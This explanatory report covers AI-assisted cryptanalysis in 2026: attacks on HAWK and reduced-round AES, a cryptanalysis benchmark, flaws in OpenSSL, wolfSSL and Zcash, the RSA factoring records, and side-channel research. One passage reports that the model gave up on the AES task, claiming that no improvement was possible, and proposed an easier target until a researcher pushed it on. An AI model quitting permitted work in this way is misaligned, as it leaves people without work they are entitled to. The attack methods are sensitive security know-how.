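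Specialists had known since 2025 what a new symmetry would do, but they had not found one. NIST had concluded in its second-round review that earlier techniques did not seem to work on the kind of numbers HAWK uses. According to Straznickas and Weis, every related attack they knew of had relied on complex conjugation, and the new attack came from trying a different operation. Mythos Preview, directed by someone outside the field, combined recent results better than the experts had, but it did not invent a new branch of mathematics.

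### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's second result is a smaller advance against a much more important cipher, AES. AES became a US standard in 2001, and cryptographers have studied it more than almost any other cipher. The best attacks on all ten rounds are only about four times faster than trying every key.

Mythos Preview improved an attack from 2013 on seven rounds. The attack, known as meet-in-the-middle, works in three stages:

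1. The attacker makes a table of the patterns that the middle rounds can produce. This doesn't require the key.
2. The attacker obtains encryptions of a large number of carefully chosen messages.
3. The attacker guesses a few bytes of the key, uses them to undo the outer rounds, and looks up the resulting pattern in the table. A match suggests that the guess is right.

Each byte has 256 possible values, so an attacker can save a lot of work by not having to guess one. In 2010, researchers noticed that one unknown byte affected only the order of the values in a pattern. They recorded only how often each value occurred, so they no longer had to guess that byte.

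Mythos Preview found a way to do the same for another byte. This one is harder to remove because its effect passes through the S-box, a table that AES uses to replace one byte with another. The S-box follows a simple algebraic formula, which limits how the unknown byte can change the pattern. Mythos Preview designed a fingerprint of the pattern that stays the same whatever value the unknown byte has, and called the method a Möbius bridge.

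Computing the first version of the fingerprint took so long that it cancelled out the savings. After several more improvements, the running time fell from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts the operations. That makes the attack roughly 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker selects and the victim encrypts with the same key. At a trillion messages a second, this would take more than a trillion years. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the attack is no improvement overall if judged by its most demanding requirement, because collecting the messages was already the bottleneck. They also describe a version that balances time, memory and data, and lowers the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3. This reduction of about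 six and a half times is a fairer measure of the progress than 200 to 800 times.

### The researchers' part in the AES attack

In early runs on AES, Claude answered that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and it stopped after finding nothing easy. A researcher replied that models tended to give up on the problem because they treated it as impossible, and that they needed a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and made some progress on six rounds.

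The researcher next asked the model to try seven. Over the following three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, all telling it to keep looking for something new and difficult. In one of them, the researcher also rejected the model's suggestion to switch to another cipher. The main idea emerged after those three days, and the model refined it over several more. By then it had generated about a billion tokens, which again cost around $100,000.

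Nasr and Carlini say that the model discovered the improvements completely autonomously. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) points out that the model didn't decide to study AES by itself. Left alone, it would have quit or chosen an easier target. A record of the model's reasoning released by Anthropic (2026) shows that it also fell short of its task, which was to invent a new family of attacks on the level of the major techniques in the field. It improved an existing family instead.

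### Checking an attack that nobody can run

Anyone can check the HAWK-256 attack by running it and seeing whether the recovered key signs a message, but the AES attack can't be run. Nasr and Carlini, who are not cryptographers by training, took nearly a month to become confident in it, though the model had come up with the idea in about a week.

They first tested the full method on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, and it recovered all eight keys they tried. They then tested it on seven rounds of real AES with two shortcuts. They used the known key to find the right messages, which would otherwise have required the 2^105 encryptions, and built only the one table entry they needed instead of all 2^88. The attack recovered the key in 50 out of 50 trials. They also measured how often wrong guesses produce false matches and proved a limit on this, assuming wrong guesses behave randomly,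 using Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs.

These tests are good evidence that the method works. The exact speed-up is less certain because it depends on how one compares table lookups with other operations, but the attack is too slow for this uncertainty to matter in practice.

If models produce many more theoretical attacks, people may not be able to check them all, because a wrong claim about a cipher can take far longer to disprove than a false bug report.

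### LEA and Serpent

Another result from the same project drew less attention but is a larger improvement. LEA is a cipher for small, low-power devices and is part of an international standard. The best previous attack on 13 of its 24 rounds was purely theoretical because it needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found an attack that needs fewer than 2^30 (about a billion) messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

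This turned a theoretical break of the reduced cipher into a practical one. Anyone with the code can easily check it by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. As of July, Anthropic had not published the details and was still working out why some keys were harder to recover than others. The attack does not break the full cipher, which has 11 more rounds.

Mythos Preview also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a cipher that lost to AES in the competition to become the US standard. Earlier attacks had needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages. The model improved attacks on three other designs, including the old hash function SHA-1, each by less than tenfold.

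### CryptanalysisBench

The successes Anthropic announced don't show how often models fail, because Anthropic chose which ones to announce. CryptanalysisBench gives a better idea of this. Researchers from several universities and Anthropic built it from 191 real schemes, including ciphers, signatures, hash functions and key-exchange methods. Most are entries that NIST did not select in four competitions.

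The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical breaks. The second contains 142 schemes, nearly all without a published practical attack. Models try to break these at full strength and in three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains reduced-round versions of AES and six other ciphers, each just beyond what anyone can break in practice.

The benchmark checks success with a game. One program holds the secret key and answers only certain requests, such as encrypting a message. The agent works on a separate machine and must write an attack that wins, for instance by recovering the key or forging a message. The benchmark then runs the attack again with new secrets. In some games the attacker only has to tell two cases apart, and a random guess would be right half the time. The attack must therefore win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would do about once in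 800 tries.

A model gets credit for a scheme if either of two runs succeeds:

| Model | Schemes with known breaks (of 49) | Other schemes at full strength | Other schemes in any version (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |

The published percentages for full strength fit a total of 135 schemes, not 142, probably because the seven ciphers in the challenge set, including AES, were not tested at full strength. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about full-strength AES.

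The models differed more in carrying out attacks than in spotting weaknesses. In the first tier, even models that failed had usually identified the right flaw but then ran out of time. Some chose a harder goal than necessary, such as recovering the whole key when a forgery would have been enough. Others handed the problem to general-purpose solving software that never finished. No model broke SIKE, even though researchers had broken it in an hour on a laptop and the attack has been public for years. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, was not far behind the others on known breaks, but it broke far fewer of the remaining schemes than Mythos 5.

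The game format excludes attacks that are too slow to run. A model that rediscovered the weakness in HAWK-512 or the new method for seven-round AES would get no credit, so low scores on strong schemes don't rule out theoretical progress.

### What the full-strength breaks were

Together, the five models broke 14 different schemes at full strength. Ten had bugs in the sample code their designers submitted, and two had specifications that left out a necessary safeguard. Only two, SpoC and KINDI, had a flaw in the design itself.

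SpoC encrypts messages and detects tampering. It normally scrambles its internal state before handling a message, but one version skips this step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found that an attacker could exploit this by requesting encryptions of one empty message and one short message. The replies reveal the internal state after a single scrambling step, which the attacker can reverse to recover the full 128-bit key. Earlier published attacks had worked only on weakened versions or needed a lot of data.

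KINDI lets two computers agree on a secret key. Similar schemes check an incoming message by decrypting it, encrypting the result again and comparing that with the original message. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, and offered a proof that it was unnecessary because only one encrypted message could produce any given key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong and that slightly altered messages could produce the same key. An attacker can gradually recover the secret by sending altered messages and observing which ones still work.

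As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published either flaw. This may be partly because few experts had looked closely, since both schemes had already dropped out of NIST's competitions and the SpoC flaw is simple once pointed out. Finding such flaws would still be useful to an attacker, because many lesser-known ciphers in real products have had little scrutiny too.

Results on the weakened versions were similar. Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes by real cryptanalysis at the easiest setting but only about eight at the hardest, where the other models broke about one each. Every model also had eight or nine wins that came from mistakes in how the benchmark weakened a scheme. Claude Opus 4.8 had helped choose many of the weaker settings, and some removed more protection than intended.

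### Testing for memorised answers

All 49 schemes in the first tier have published breaks, so a model could have read the answers in training. Fluri and colleagues checked the records of successful runs to see how each model had arrived at its attack. About 78% of the breaks used a flaw in the design rather than a bug in the sample code, but the records did not always show whether the model had recalled the flaw from a paper or worked it out. Opus 4.8 was especially good at reconstructing published attacks.

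In another test, models received the paper that described the known attack. This helped less than one might expect. On a signature scheme called pqsigrm, it made the result worse, because the model pursued the paper's computationally intensive attack and missed one that needed less computation, which it had found without the paper.

The best control was AIMer, a signature scheme that won a Korean competition. Researchers published an efficient attack on its core in May 2026, after the reported end of the models' training data. In the task, the attacker could observe the core running with the same secret and many different public settings. Allowing fewer settings made the task harder.

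Four of the six models tested on AIMer recovered the secret at one or more levels of difficulty. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 did so with 25 settings, whereas the simpler of the two methods in the human paper needed about 109. No model succeeded with 15 or fewer, and none found the paper's more powerful method. Results were also erratic, as Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 settings but failed with no limit, which should have been easier. Models can therefore work out some attacks without having read them, but a single success or failure is weak evidence of how reliable they are.

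### What had not fallen by December 2026

Nobody has published an AI attack that breaks a widely used cipher or signature standard at full strength. The challenge set gives an idea of how far away such a break was before the July results. These are the best attacks that Fluri and colleagues list, compared with the cost of trying every key:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Cost of the attack | Cost of trying every key |
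|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^99 | 2^128 |
| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | 2^148 | 2^256 |
| Present-80 | 29 of 31 | 2^79 | 2^80 |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 of 32 | 2^62 | 2^64 |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | 2^61 | 2^64 |

The number of rounds broken can be a misleading measure of a cipher's weakness. The attack on 29 of Present's 31 rounds is barely faster than trying every key. Simon and Speck look weak mainly because these versions have short keys.

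The cryptographer Aumasson thinks the most telling part of the AES work may be that Mythos Preview found no stronger attack. He expects language models to find errors in published attacks and proofs but not to break ciphers of this type. The evidence for that is limited, since one model spent about a week on the seven-round attack and a later model might do better.

Schemes based on lattices and similar structures look more exposed, and the newest results concern them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers with results from an unreleased Claude model. One describes a faster way for a quantum computer to attack the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST chose to protect data from quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would still need vastly more operations than there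 are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of lattice schemes. The quantum attack is a separate advance from the weakness in HAWK, which had not affected these standards.

Rumours before the release had claimed much more. Martin reports that one of them was false: that an AI company had broken RSA, an older system that still protects much of the internet. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), from the Chinese news site 新华网, describes a new review group of 21 cryptographers, which said the reported attacks fell far short of breaking NIST's standards. Anthropic agreed that the attacks posed no practical threat but said they reduced confidence in the long-term security of lattices with this kind of structure.

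The review group also asked AI companies to publish which attacks their models had tried without success, which systems had held up, and how much computing power the attempts had used. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a cipher has survived a serious attack by the best models or never faced one.

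## Flaws in cryptographic software and keys that are too short

Attackers seldom need to defeat a cipher's mathematics, because the software around it is usually easier to attack. A program can encrypt most of a message but leave the last few bytes readable, or accept a signature without checking what it covers. Code that gives the right answers can still leak a key through its timing. A key may also be so short that a known method can break it. Even in CryptanalysisBench, which was designed to test mathematical skill, most of the full-strength breaks came from bugs in sample code.

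Careful developers make these mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026) found sixteen bugs in libraries from Cryspen. Some of these libraries rest on formally verified specifications, but a proof covers only the properties that somebody chose to prove. One function rejected 75% of valid signatures, and one program connected to websites without checking their certificates.

### Why coding mistakes suit AI better

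A cipher has one design, which experts may have studied for decades, but many programmers write their own versions of it, and each version can contain new mistakes. Mythos Preview needed a new idea about the cipher to improve the attack on AES, whereas a model only has to notice that a program does not do what it should to find a coding mistake. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could reliably distinguish what a program does from what it should do.

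Coding mistakes are also easier to confirm than attacks on ciphers. Anthropic's researchers spent hundreds of hours validating the AES attack and writing it up, according to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*. A sanitizer can confirm a memory bug as soon as the program runs. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real.

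Errors in the cryptography itself are harder to confirm than memory bugs. A program that accepts a forged certificate doesn't crash, so a fuzzer won't detect the error, and Carlini and colleagues say they cannot check such findings as reliably as memory bugs. But if an agent can identify the rule the software should follow, it can write its own test, such as forging a certificate and checking whether the library accepts it.

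### The twelve OpenSSL flaws

OpenSSL is one of the most widely used encryption libraries on the internet. On 27 January 2026 it announced twelve vulnerabilities, and AISLE says its automated system found all of them. The entries in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* name AISLE's staff as finders of all twelve, with an outside researcher sharing the credit for one. They fall into these groups:

| Type of flaw | Number | Worst likely result |
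|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the intended memory | 4 | The attacker may be able to run code |
| Type confusion | 3 | The program crashes |
| Using an empty memory address | 2 | The program crashes |
| Reserving too much memory | 1 | The service slows down or stops |
| Cryptographic error | 2 | Part of a message or file has no protection |

Nine of the twelve are therefore memory errors that happen to be in a cryptographic library, so they are better evidence that AI is good at finding memory bugs than that it understands cryptography.

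The only flaw that OpenSSL rated "high" is of this kind. When reading a certain type of encrypted message, the library copied a value from the message into a fixed-size space without checking the value's length, as the chat program did with the long nickname. The overflow happened before the library checked whether the message was genuine, so an attacker did not need a key. Whether the attacker could then run code depended on the machine's mitigations.

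Both cryptographic errors were of low severity. In one, a command-line tool for signing files read only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file when it used certain signature methods, but still reported success. Anyone could change the rest of the file undetected if the recipient checked it with the same tool. The other error affected OCB, a way of applying a cipher to long messages. It could leave up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted and open to tampering, but only in programs that called a low-level function directly.

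Some of the twelve flaws dated from 1998, according to TechRadar, so many people had missed them. AISLE also did well over a longer period. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a post in which AISLE says it was credited with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 catalogue numbers. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort) reports that it found five of the next seven in April. These counts of confirmed flaws leave out any false alarms, but AISLE's staff also wrote or helped write the fixes for five of the January flaws, which saved the maintainers some of the work that AI reports usually create.

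### Forged certificates

Mythos Preview found more serious cryptographic errors. Carlini and colleagues report weaknesses in how the most popular cryptographic libraries handle TLS, which protects web connections, SSH, which protects remote logins, and AES-GCM, a common way of using AES. Some of the bugs let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private communications. All of them came from mistakes in the code rather than flaws in the underlying algorithms.

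One of the best-documented examples is in wolfSSL, another encryption library. When a browser or other program connects to a website, the site presents a certificate that links its name to its public key. A trusted authority signs the certificate, and the program checks the signature. The certificate and the authority's key each carry a label for the type of signature.

According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, wolfSSL used the certificate's label to prepare the data for checking and the authority's label to choose the check, but never confirmed that the two labels matched. If they didn't, the check could pass regardless of the certificate's contents. An attacker could then use only public information to forge a certificate for any website, and impersonate that site to anyone whose connection they could intercept.

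Both Claude and wolfSSL's developers rated the flaw critical, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Anthropic reported it on 26 March 2026, and a patch came out on 8 April. The attack exploited only a missing comparison between two labels and did not break the signature method itself, which would have been a historic result in mathematics.

Anthropic's scan led to eight vulnerability listings in total. wolfSSL says it was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models, none of which had found these flaws. This is some evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding them, though Anthropic's own researchers ran the new model and may have searched harder.

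Severity ratings for wolfSSL flaws were less consistent when they were memory bugs. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes one that let the library read past the end of its input. Claude and an outside security firm rated it high, but wolfSSL's developers rated it low.

### The Zcash counterfeiting flaw

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom and how much. Its Orchard pool holds these private funds. Because the public cannot check each payment there, the payer's software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a payment follows the rules without revealing its details. Programmers write the rules as a long list of equations called constraints. If they leave one out, the software can produce a valid proof of something false.

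The mathematics of Orchard's proof system was sound, but the rules it enforced lacked a constraint that should have forced two steps of a calculation to use the same value. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), this omission let a payer get around the check that ties a transaction to the correct key.

Wilcox, McGee and Hornby write in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that someone who knew about the flaw could have created unlimited counterfeit coins inside Orchard without detection. It was live from May 2022 until developers rushed out a fix at the start of June 2026. BlockSec notes that several audits had missed it. Zcash lost more than 40% of its value after the disclosure.

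Taylor Hornby, a security engineer who knew Zcash well, found the flaw on 29 May. Shielded Labs, which funds Zcash development, had hired him in April to look for vulnerabilities. He chose the target, built his own scaffold and prompts, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to examine Orchard's constraints the day after the model's release. With the model's help, he then wrote a complete exploit and used it to create counterfeit coins on a private test network. AI sped up a specialist's search in this case, which does not show that someone without his knowledge would have found the flaw.

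Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone abused the flaw earlier, because leading cryptographers had missed it for years and few people had the skill to find it. They also say that Hornby's tools were available only to security researchers, although Opus 4.8 itself was on general release. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the privacy that protects honest users would also hide counterfeit coins.

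Shielded Labs has proposed moving funds to a new pool and counting what leaves Orchard, so that no more could leave than had entered. A commenter on the Zcash forum objected that a counterfeiter could move fake coins first, leaving honest owners unable to withdraw theirs. Shielded Labs also plans to prove mathematically that Orchard's constraints contain no further bugs.

### The RSA factoring records

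Even correct software is insecure if its key is too short. RSA uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. The primes are easy to find when the number is small, such as 3,233, which is 53 × 61. Anyone who finds the primes for a real key can work out its private half, then decrypt messages or forge signatures.

RSA keys have to be much longer than AES keys because factoring methods are far faster than trying every possibility. Cook calculates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 74-bit key for a symmetric cipher.

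Researchers use a set of published challenge numbers to measure progress. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, when a team used about 2,700 years of processor time spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to SciTechDaily. It fell twice in September 2026:

- **862 bits, 3 September:** Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a number with 260 decimal digits. Lu gave few details at first and said he had used "good old paper and pencil", which Scientific American took as a possible joke. kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, reports that he had help from AI agents and GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.
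- **896 bits, 19 September:** Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with Claude. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two primes, so anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them.

Neither record needed new mathematics. The standard method, the number field sieve, collects a huge number of small arithmetic relationships and combines them to reveal the primes. Many machines can share the collecting. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software for this method to run on GPUs, and that the work used otherwise idle machines. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out to around 1,100 GPUs running at once.

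This task suited a coding agent because the method was already known, the agent could test its changes on smaller numbers, and the final answer was easy to check. The records provide little evidence about whether AI can find a better factoring method.

### What the records mean for longer keys

The work needed by the number field sieve grows roughly in line with

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

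where N is the number to factor. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, estimates on this basis that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to break than RSA-896. Applying the same formula to other lengths, and starting from Weis's 30 GPU-years, gives these rough costs:

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 times | 4.5 years |
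| 862 bits | 0.4 times | 12 years |
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 years |
| 1024 bits | 30 times | 900 years |
| 2048 bits | 35 billion times | 1 trillion years |

A group with Weis's 1,100 GPUs could therefore break a 1024-bit key in about ten months. At $2 per GPU per hour, renting them would cost about $16 million. The real cost could be higher, because the formula leaves out memory and the final step is hard to divide between machines. The estimate still fits Weis's view, reported by Ivezic, that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break such keys.

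Breaking each key takes a separate computation, so nobody would spend this much to read one person's shopping orders. A key that signs software updates for millions of devices would be a more attractive target, because whoever broke it could sign malicious updates that every device would accept.

The price has probably fallen since September. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys and also cut the cost of forging signatures with them (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Unlike the September records, this work improved the attacks themselves. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

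Also in November, Google's AI system Cogentic proved that a factoring method can achieve the kind of growth in the formula above, with its exponent of 1/3. The best previous proof, from 1992, had an exponent of 1/2 (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*). The new proof is a theoretical advance that does not make any key easier to break, because the number field sieve already seems to achieve 1/3 in practice, although its speed rests on unproven assumptions.

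At the efficiency of Weis's run, a billion GPUs would need about a thousand years to factor one 2048-bit key. Faster software alone will not make this practical, so the main known threat to these keys is a large quantum computer. NIST plans to discourage 2048-bit RSA after 2030 and to disallow RSA after 2035. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that AI companies have also backed a move to quantum-resistant methods.

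## Side-channel attacks

A side-channel attack works out a secret key from signals such as timing or power use, without breaking the cipher or the program. It can therefore succeed even if the software is correct and the key is long.

Suppose a website compares a typed password with the real one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess if the first letter is right. If the password has eight lowercase letters, an attacker who can measure this delay needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. An attacker who can't may need up to 26^8, or about 209 billion.

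### How computers leak secrets

Caches also leak information through timing. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor has used recently, and programs on the same machine often share one. *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Prime+Probe, which researchers had demonstrated by 2006. The attacker's program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits for the victim's program to run, and then times reading the data back. A slow read means the victim's program pushed some of that data out, which shows roughly what memory it used. Some encryption programs look up different parts of a table depending on the key, so knowing what memory they used can be enough to work out the key.

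Spectre, disclosed in 2018, uses the cache differently. Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the data it read stay in the cache. The attacker causes a wrong prediction that makes the processor read a secret, then recovers the secret by timing memory accesses.

A chip's power use also depends slightly on the data it handles. An attacker targeting AES records the power use during many encryptions, then tries all 256 possible values for one byte of the key. For each value, the attacker predicts which encryptions should have used more power. The right value usually fits the recordings better than the other 255. The attacker can repeat this for each of the 16 bytes in a 128-bit key, which takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. Electromagnetic signals from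 the chip can reveal the key in the same way.

Operating systems leak information through the statistics they give to apps. For example, an app can check how much disk space is free on a phone, and opening a particular website changes that number in a recognisable pattern. Signals like this usually reveal what the phone's owner is doing rather than a cryptographic key.

Software can read timing, cache effects and system statistics without special equipment. Power and electromagnetic signals usually require a probe close to the chip, so the attacker needs physical access to the device. But some processors let software read their energy use. AMD describes an attack called PowerHook that uses these readings against protected virtual machines (simulated computers that share a server). The attacker makes the processor repeat part of the victim's program until the signal is clear enough to reveal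 bytes of an AES key.

### The three steps of an attack

The attacker first finds a signal that depends on the secret, then records it despite noise, and finally infers the secret statistically.

Noise can be much larger than the signal, because other programs and the network add random delays. Averaging helps, but slowly. If single measurements typically vary by σ, the average of n independent measurements varies by about

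σ / √n.

Suppose a correct letter delays the website's reply by one microsecond, while random delays vary by 100 microseconds. After 10,000 measurements, the average reply time still varies by one microsecond, as much as the signal. After 90,000, it varies by a third of a microsecond, and the correct letter starts to stand out.

Real side-channel attacks can be slow. The Hacker News describes two examples from August 2026. In one, researchers stole a login token from another program on Cloudflare's servers at up to 12 bits per second. In the other, two MIT researchers read the Linux kernel's memory at about five bytes per second with 92% accuracy, and they found and read the file of scrambled passwords in five of ten attempts.

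### Neural networks and the third step

Neural networks have helped with the third step for about a decade. Some chips add random delays, which make recordings hard to compare because the revealing moment comes at a different point in each one. In a 2017 paper, Cagli, Dumas and Prouff used neural networks to overcome this defence, and in work from 2023, Bursztein and colleagues used them to attack cryptographic hardware through its power use (both cited by Fluri and colleagues).

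The 2017 attack was a profiling attack, in which the attacker first trains on recordings from a similar device whose key they know. Newer attacks can work without the second device. Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* describes how a small neural network recovered a key from the electromagnetic signal of a chip running the sample code for ML-KEM, one of NIST's quantum-resistant standards. The attack exploited how the code ran on the chip and did not break the mathematics.

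Much of the public research on side channels has used simple microcontrollers, according to *Reality Check on Side-Channels*, so researchers know less about attacking complex processors like those in phones. These neural networks also only interpret recordings. A person still has to find the signal and collect the data, though language-model agents have started to take over parts of that work.

### SCAgent's search for signals on iPhones

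The most detailed test of the first step is in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents SCAgent, a system built to find side channels in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. The attacker in the tests is an ordinary app without special permissions that poses as an audio player so it can run in the background. It tries to work out which app or website the phone's owner has opened.

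Google's Gemini 3 Pro plays two roles in the search. As the proposer, it reads documentation about iOS and suggests signals in batches of ten, with a way to measure each. As the verifier, it helps put every suggestion through three checks:

1. The signal has to fit what the documentation says about iOS.
2. An ordinary app has to be able to measure it in the background.
3. In a small trial, it has to identify the right app or website at least twice as often as random guessing.

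The system sends the proposer the reasons suggestions failed, and the search ends when fewer than two in a batch of ten pass. Of Gemini's 80 suggestions, 39 passed. Thirty of the rest revealed too little, ten broke iOS's restrictions on apps, and one was a duplicate. At the prices Xu and colleagues give, the eight batches cost about $1.76 in model usage.

Nobody had previously reported these 39 ways of measuring activity on iOS, though many of the underlying effects were already known. One method tracks free disk space. Others give the phone's graphics or AI chip a small task and time it, because the task takes longer when another app is using the chip.

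The third check is easy to pass. In a trial with 100 apps, random guessing is right 1% of the time, so a signal that was right 2% of the time would pass. Not all 39 methods are therefore strong attacks, though some work very well alone. Free disk space, for example, identified the right app 93.1% of the time.

### How much the language model contributed

SCAgent next chose a small set of signals and recorded them while the phone opened each of 100 popular apps and 100 popular websites 50 times. It used 40 recordings of each to train a classifier to tell them apart and the other 10 to test it. The classifier was a pretrained neural network for tables of data, not a language model.

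| Signals and classifier | Correct app | Correct website |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack on iOS, from 2023 | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| Best set of older signals with SCAgent's classifier | 97.8% | 93.6% |
| SCAgent's full choice of signals | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| SCAgent with new signals only | 95.0% | 90.1% |

Most of the improvement on apps came from the classifier, which was already right 97.8% of the time using only older signals. SCAgent's choice of signals added 0.3 percentage points, or three of the 1,000 test recordings. On websites, it added about three points. The last row is the best evidence of what the language model contributed, because it shows that SCAgent's new signals would still be enough for an accurate attack if Apple blocked every signal that earlier researchers had reported.

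Every test recording came from one of the 100 apps or websites the classifier had trained on. A phone's owner may open others, so the attack would probably make more mistakes in real use.

SCAgent also looked for in-app actions that people might want to keep private. An agent explored the Android versions of popular apps, a model picked out the sensitive actions, and people matched these to the same actions in the iPhone versions. In Flo, a health app, the attack distinguished six actions, including turning on pregnancy tracking, with 97.1% accuracy.

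Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on iOS 15 and 16 because they needed to remove Apple's restrictions from the phones to collect so many recordings automatically. The attack works on an unmodified phone. In a smaller test on iOS 26.4.2, it identified the right website 96.5% of the time and the right app 82.0% of the time. The website test had 1,200 test recordings, but the researchers had to collect the app recordings by hand and, for each app, made only four for training and one for testing. The lower app score may be due to limited training data rather than better protection in iOS 26.

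Blocking these signals is difficult. When the researchers simulated a limit on how often iOS updates its statistics, the attack still identified more than 90% of websites. Adding random noise cut this to about 30%, but would also make the readings less useful to legitimate apps. Xu and colleagues reported the signals to Apple in January 2026. Their monitoring app passed App Store review, but they never released it.

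SCAgent uses only signals that an app can get through the operating system. It does not probe caches directly or use power or electromagnetic signals, although one of its methods times ordinary memory reads, whose speed depends partly on the cache. Xu and colleagues expect that extending it to those channels would require new ways to measure signals, handle noise and check proposals.

### Power analysis run by a language model

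A second project, *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026), used a language-model agent for power analysis. The agent ran the measurements and chose how to analyse them. Its target was an AES circuit on a CW305, a circuit board made for side-channel research.

The circuit was "unrolled", meaning that it had separate hardware for every round of AES instead of reusing it. The rounds' power use therefore overlaps, which hides the part an attacker wants to see. The agent first tried the standard method, which compares predicted with measured power use, but the correlation was only about 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The agent then subtracted a baseline recording to cancel the power use of the other rounds. This raised the peak correlation above 0.318 for all 16 bytes it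 examined.

The recordings were probably real measurements, because the CW305 is a physical board and Gurram and colleagues refer to "physical signatures" in its power use. But in their abstract they do not state this outright, name the model, give the number of recordings or make clear whether the agent recovered the full key.

The baseline's correlation of 0.11 has to be judged against the number of recordings, because chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√n in n recordings. With 100 recordings, that is 0.1, so chance could easily explain a result of 0.11. With 10,000, it is 0.01, and 0.11 would clearly show that the standard method was already working. Gurram and colleagues call the 0.11 statistically insignificant, which implies that they used fairly few recordings. If so, the standard method might have worked with more data.

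The result suggests that an agent can respond sensibly when a textbook method fails. It is weak evidence that agents can extract keys from commercial devices, because the test target was mounted on a board designed to make measurement easy and commercial devices are not.

### New processor flaws in 2025 and 2026

The first step is harder when it requires finding a new flaw in a processor, because manufacturers keep most of the design secret. Automated testing tools and human specialists found the best-known flaws of this period.

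*Fuzzilicon* (Lenzen, Rostami and colleagues, 2025) adapted fuzzing to Intel's Goldmont processors. A fuzzer normally cannot see which internal code each input reaches in a processor. The researchers got this feedback by using Intel's system for updating microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. They found two new Spectre-type flaws, and their tool rediscovered a group of flaws previously found by hand.

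*TREVEX* (2026) describes a tool that looks for data leaking between programs that should be separate. Researchers ran it on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin. It found a new flaw in AMD processors that could let even a malicious website read operating system data. AMD considers the practical risk limited, partly because the flaw exposes only a narrow kind of data.

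People found three other flaws in the technology that AMD uses to protect a customer's virtual machine from the company running the server:

- **StackWarp, January 2026:** Theobald (2026), in *StackWarp*, credits Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre. The attacker disturbs the processor's record of where a program keeps its temporary data, and can use this to skip a password check.
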